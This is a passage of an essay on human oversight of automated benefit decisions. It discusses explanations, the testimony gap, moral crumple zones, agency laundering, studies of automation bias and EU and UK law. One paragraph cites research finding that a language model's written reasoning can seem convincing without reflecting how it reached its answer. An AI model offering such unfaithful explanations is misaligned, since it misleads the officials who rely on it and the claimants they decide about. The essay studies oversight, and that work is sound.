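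Herbert also has other ways to settle a disagreement. Baum and colleagues concede that he could sometimes rely on his own or the software's track record. He could also call April's previous employers. A benefits official could call the claimant and ask what happens on the day after a walk. The answer may be more useful than learning how the software weighed a file that lacked this information.

Explanations can mislead too. Kozlovski cites Barez and colleagues, who found that the reasoning a language model writes can be convincing without reflecting how it reached its answer. If Herbert received a false explanation that April lacked experience, he would be even less likely to suspect discrimination, and would still have an excuse. Santoni de Sio argues that explainable software is neither necessary nor sufficient to close responsibility gaps.

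Baum and colleagues claim more modestly that explanations are often the best way to make someone responsible. They allow exceptions where the stakes are very low or there is no time for an explanation, as when a driverless car has to brake. For benefit decisions, where there usually is time, their argument is persuasive as long as the explanation is accurate. An explanation would also help with the reasons gap, since the official could adopt the software's reasons as her own or reject them. But she might do either without thinking about the claimant.

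### Standing behind what a machine says

A machine cannot answer for its explanations, even when they are accurate, and this is the basis of what Sparrow and Flenady call the testimony gap. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The squawk is a reliable sign that something red is there, but the parrot does not grasp that red things are coloured or that they are not green. A person who says the same words commits herself to these consequences, and others can ask her to defend what she said.

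Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs, like the squawks, can justify what we believe or do only if a person vouches for them. If an official is asked why she refused a claim and only cites the machine's output, she is offering an excuse rather than a justification.

Sparrow and Flenady answer the objection that we trust thermometers every day by arguing that we are relying on a person without noticing it, since a manufacturer, a regulator or someone else has usually vouched for the machine already. The person who vouches need not know how the machine works, and it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it perform reliably over time. This is a weaker requirement than the one Baum and colleagues place on Herbert. But because the community that accepts that person's word can later decide it was wrong to do so, Sparrow and Flenady think people can plaster over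 the gap but never close it.

Sparrow and Flenady's comparison with the parrot is less convincing for language models, which can draw out many consequences of what they write. They accept this, but answer that such a model cannot stop at a red light or be held responsible if it fails to. AI systems can now control vehicles and other equipment, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that they cannot be held responsible.

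In the benefits agency, the supplier can vouch that the software is right 96 per cent of the time, but this doesn't mean anyone vouches for the statement that this particular woman can cope with ordinary life. The agency could require the official who signs the letter to vouch for that statement. If the official has no way to check it, however, the agency would be holding her responsible for a claim she could not stand behind, which Sparrow and Flenady consider unjust.

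### Crumple zones and agency laundering

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In the same way, the person protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the test driver but not Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her case is not a pure example of a human supervisor being blamed for an automated system's failure, because she had been looking at her phone. But accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about the tendency of people who supervise automation to stop paying attention, which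 is predictable when the car almost never needs them to intervene.

The benefits official has a similar job. If a newspaper reports a cruel refusal, the agency can point to her signature, and she will find it hard to prove that four minutes were not enough.

People with real control can also use a machine to avoid blame. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who mix illegal cash with income from a legitimate business. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears her colleagues' anger. She gives the decision to a committee that she knows will abolish it. When people complain, she says it was the committee's decision.

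On their definition, someone launders her agency if she meets five conditions:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. She gives another person, group or process a causal role in it.
3. She presents that person, group or process as neutral, reliable or something similar.
4. In doing so she obscures how far she caused the result.
5. As a consequence, she fails to account properly for what she is responsible for.

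The fifth condition distinguishes laundering from honest delegation. A chair might set up a committee that she expects to abolish the subject, but do so because she believes departments should govern themselves. In that case, she can give her colleagues her real reasons.

The head of a benefits agency might choose strict software because it will reduce spending, and then tell the public that an objective assessment found fewer people eligible. This would be laundering even if every refusal followed the rules. The laundering would not create a responsibility gap in the strict sense, because she would be responsible whether or not anyone found out. But claimants would question the software, or the official who signed the refusal. A human overseer could make the deception easier, because the agency could say that a person had approved every decision.

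An agency can make this less likely by publishing why it chose the software, how it expected the software to affect refusals, and how much time officials have for each case. Anyone who wanted to demand an account could then see who made the important choices.

### How often people overrule software

Many critics of oversight fear automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount evidence against them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

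Judges often depart from the recommendations of automated tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes the first randomised field trial of a tool that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. In 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. The review found no sign that judges relied too much on such tools, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time.

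The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a judge changed her mind, since she would have made many of the recommended decisions anyway. In one laboratory study in the same review, participants changed only 7 per cent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice.

People who overrule an algorithm also do not always improve the decision. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to be harsher to Black defendants. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. Others did worse and were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct.

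Experiments with deliberately wrong advice give a clearer measure of automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0 per cent of a sample of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI system, compared with 3.9 per cent of cadets at the West Point military academy. These rates are low, but the experiment did not test whether people notice problems that a system does not flag. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a more worrying result from Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

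Child protection is closer to the work of a benefits agency. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and to particular risk factors. These explanations could be good reasons or convenient ones, and it is hard to tell which from a conversation.

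Oversight can still work well. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers could consult a risk tool and were free to disagree with it. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers had the tool. This is good evidence that a person with an algorithm can do better than a person alone, but it does not show that the workers gave families more thought.

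Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial with unemployment insurance officials in Colorado. An AI model drafted questions for claimants and employers, which the officials could edit or delete. The officials liked the tool, but their work was no better or faster than that of colleagues without it. An agency therefore cannot judge its oversight by asking staff whether they find the software helpful.

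Counting how often officials overrule the software doesn't show whether their oversight works. Suppose the software makes 400 errors in 10,000 claims and an official overrules 500 decisions at random. She corrects about 20 errors but makes about 480 correct decisions wrong, so the total rises from 400 to about 860 errors. She reduces errors only if more than half of the decisions she overrules are wrong, which is difficult when only one in twenty-five of the software's decisions is wrong.

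A better test would be to mix some recommendations known to be wrong into her work and count how many she catches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on such cases and ensuring that overruling the software does not harm their careers when managers measure how many cases they complete. Both would help an official who now has to clear 120 refusals a day.

The pressure on such officials may increase. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that US health and food programmes will check people's eligibility more often from 2027, and that some states are giving part of this work to AI. Officials' skills may also fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the abilities it requires, so people are least prepared for the rare cases where their judgment matters most.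 An official who last assessed a claim from scratch five years ago may no longer recognise an unusual one. The agency could have her decide some claims without the software, which would preserve her skill and give those claimants a fresh judgment.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

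The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having an official sign off on automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. A benefits decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 if the official nearly always follows the automated recommendation.

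The EU's AI Act regulates the overseer more directly. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, remaining aware of automation bias, and disregarding or reversing its output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits count as high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

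The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not change its status. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. These would apply to a disability claim, though an agency could still automate the decision if a law authorised it and there was a substantial public interest.

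These laws mostly address the responsibility gap. They require someone who can understand the software, change the result and answer a complaint, which also helps to close control gaps. The right to contest a decision can address the reasons gap if the reviewer considers the evidence afresh, and the right to comment gives a claimant a chance to make someone listen. But claimants usually have to object to benefit from either right, and many who are ill or discouraged will not.

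None of these laws requires an official to act for the right reasons or to care about the person she refuses, and a court would probably struggle to enforce such a duty. A law could require the agency to give the official the claimant's own account and enough time to read it. Regulators could then check whether she opened it and how long she spent on each file. These checks would expose an office where nobody had the chance to take claimants seriously, though they would not prove that an official did so.
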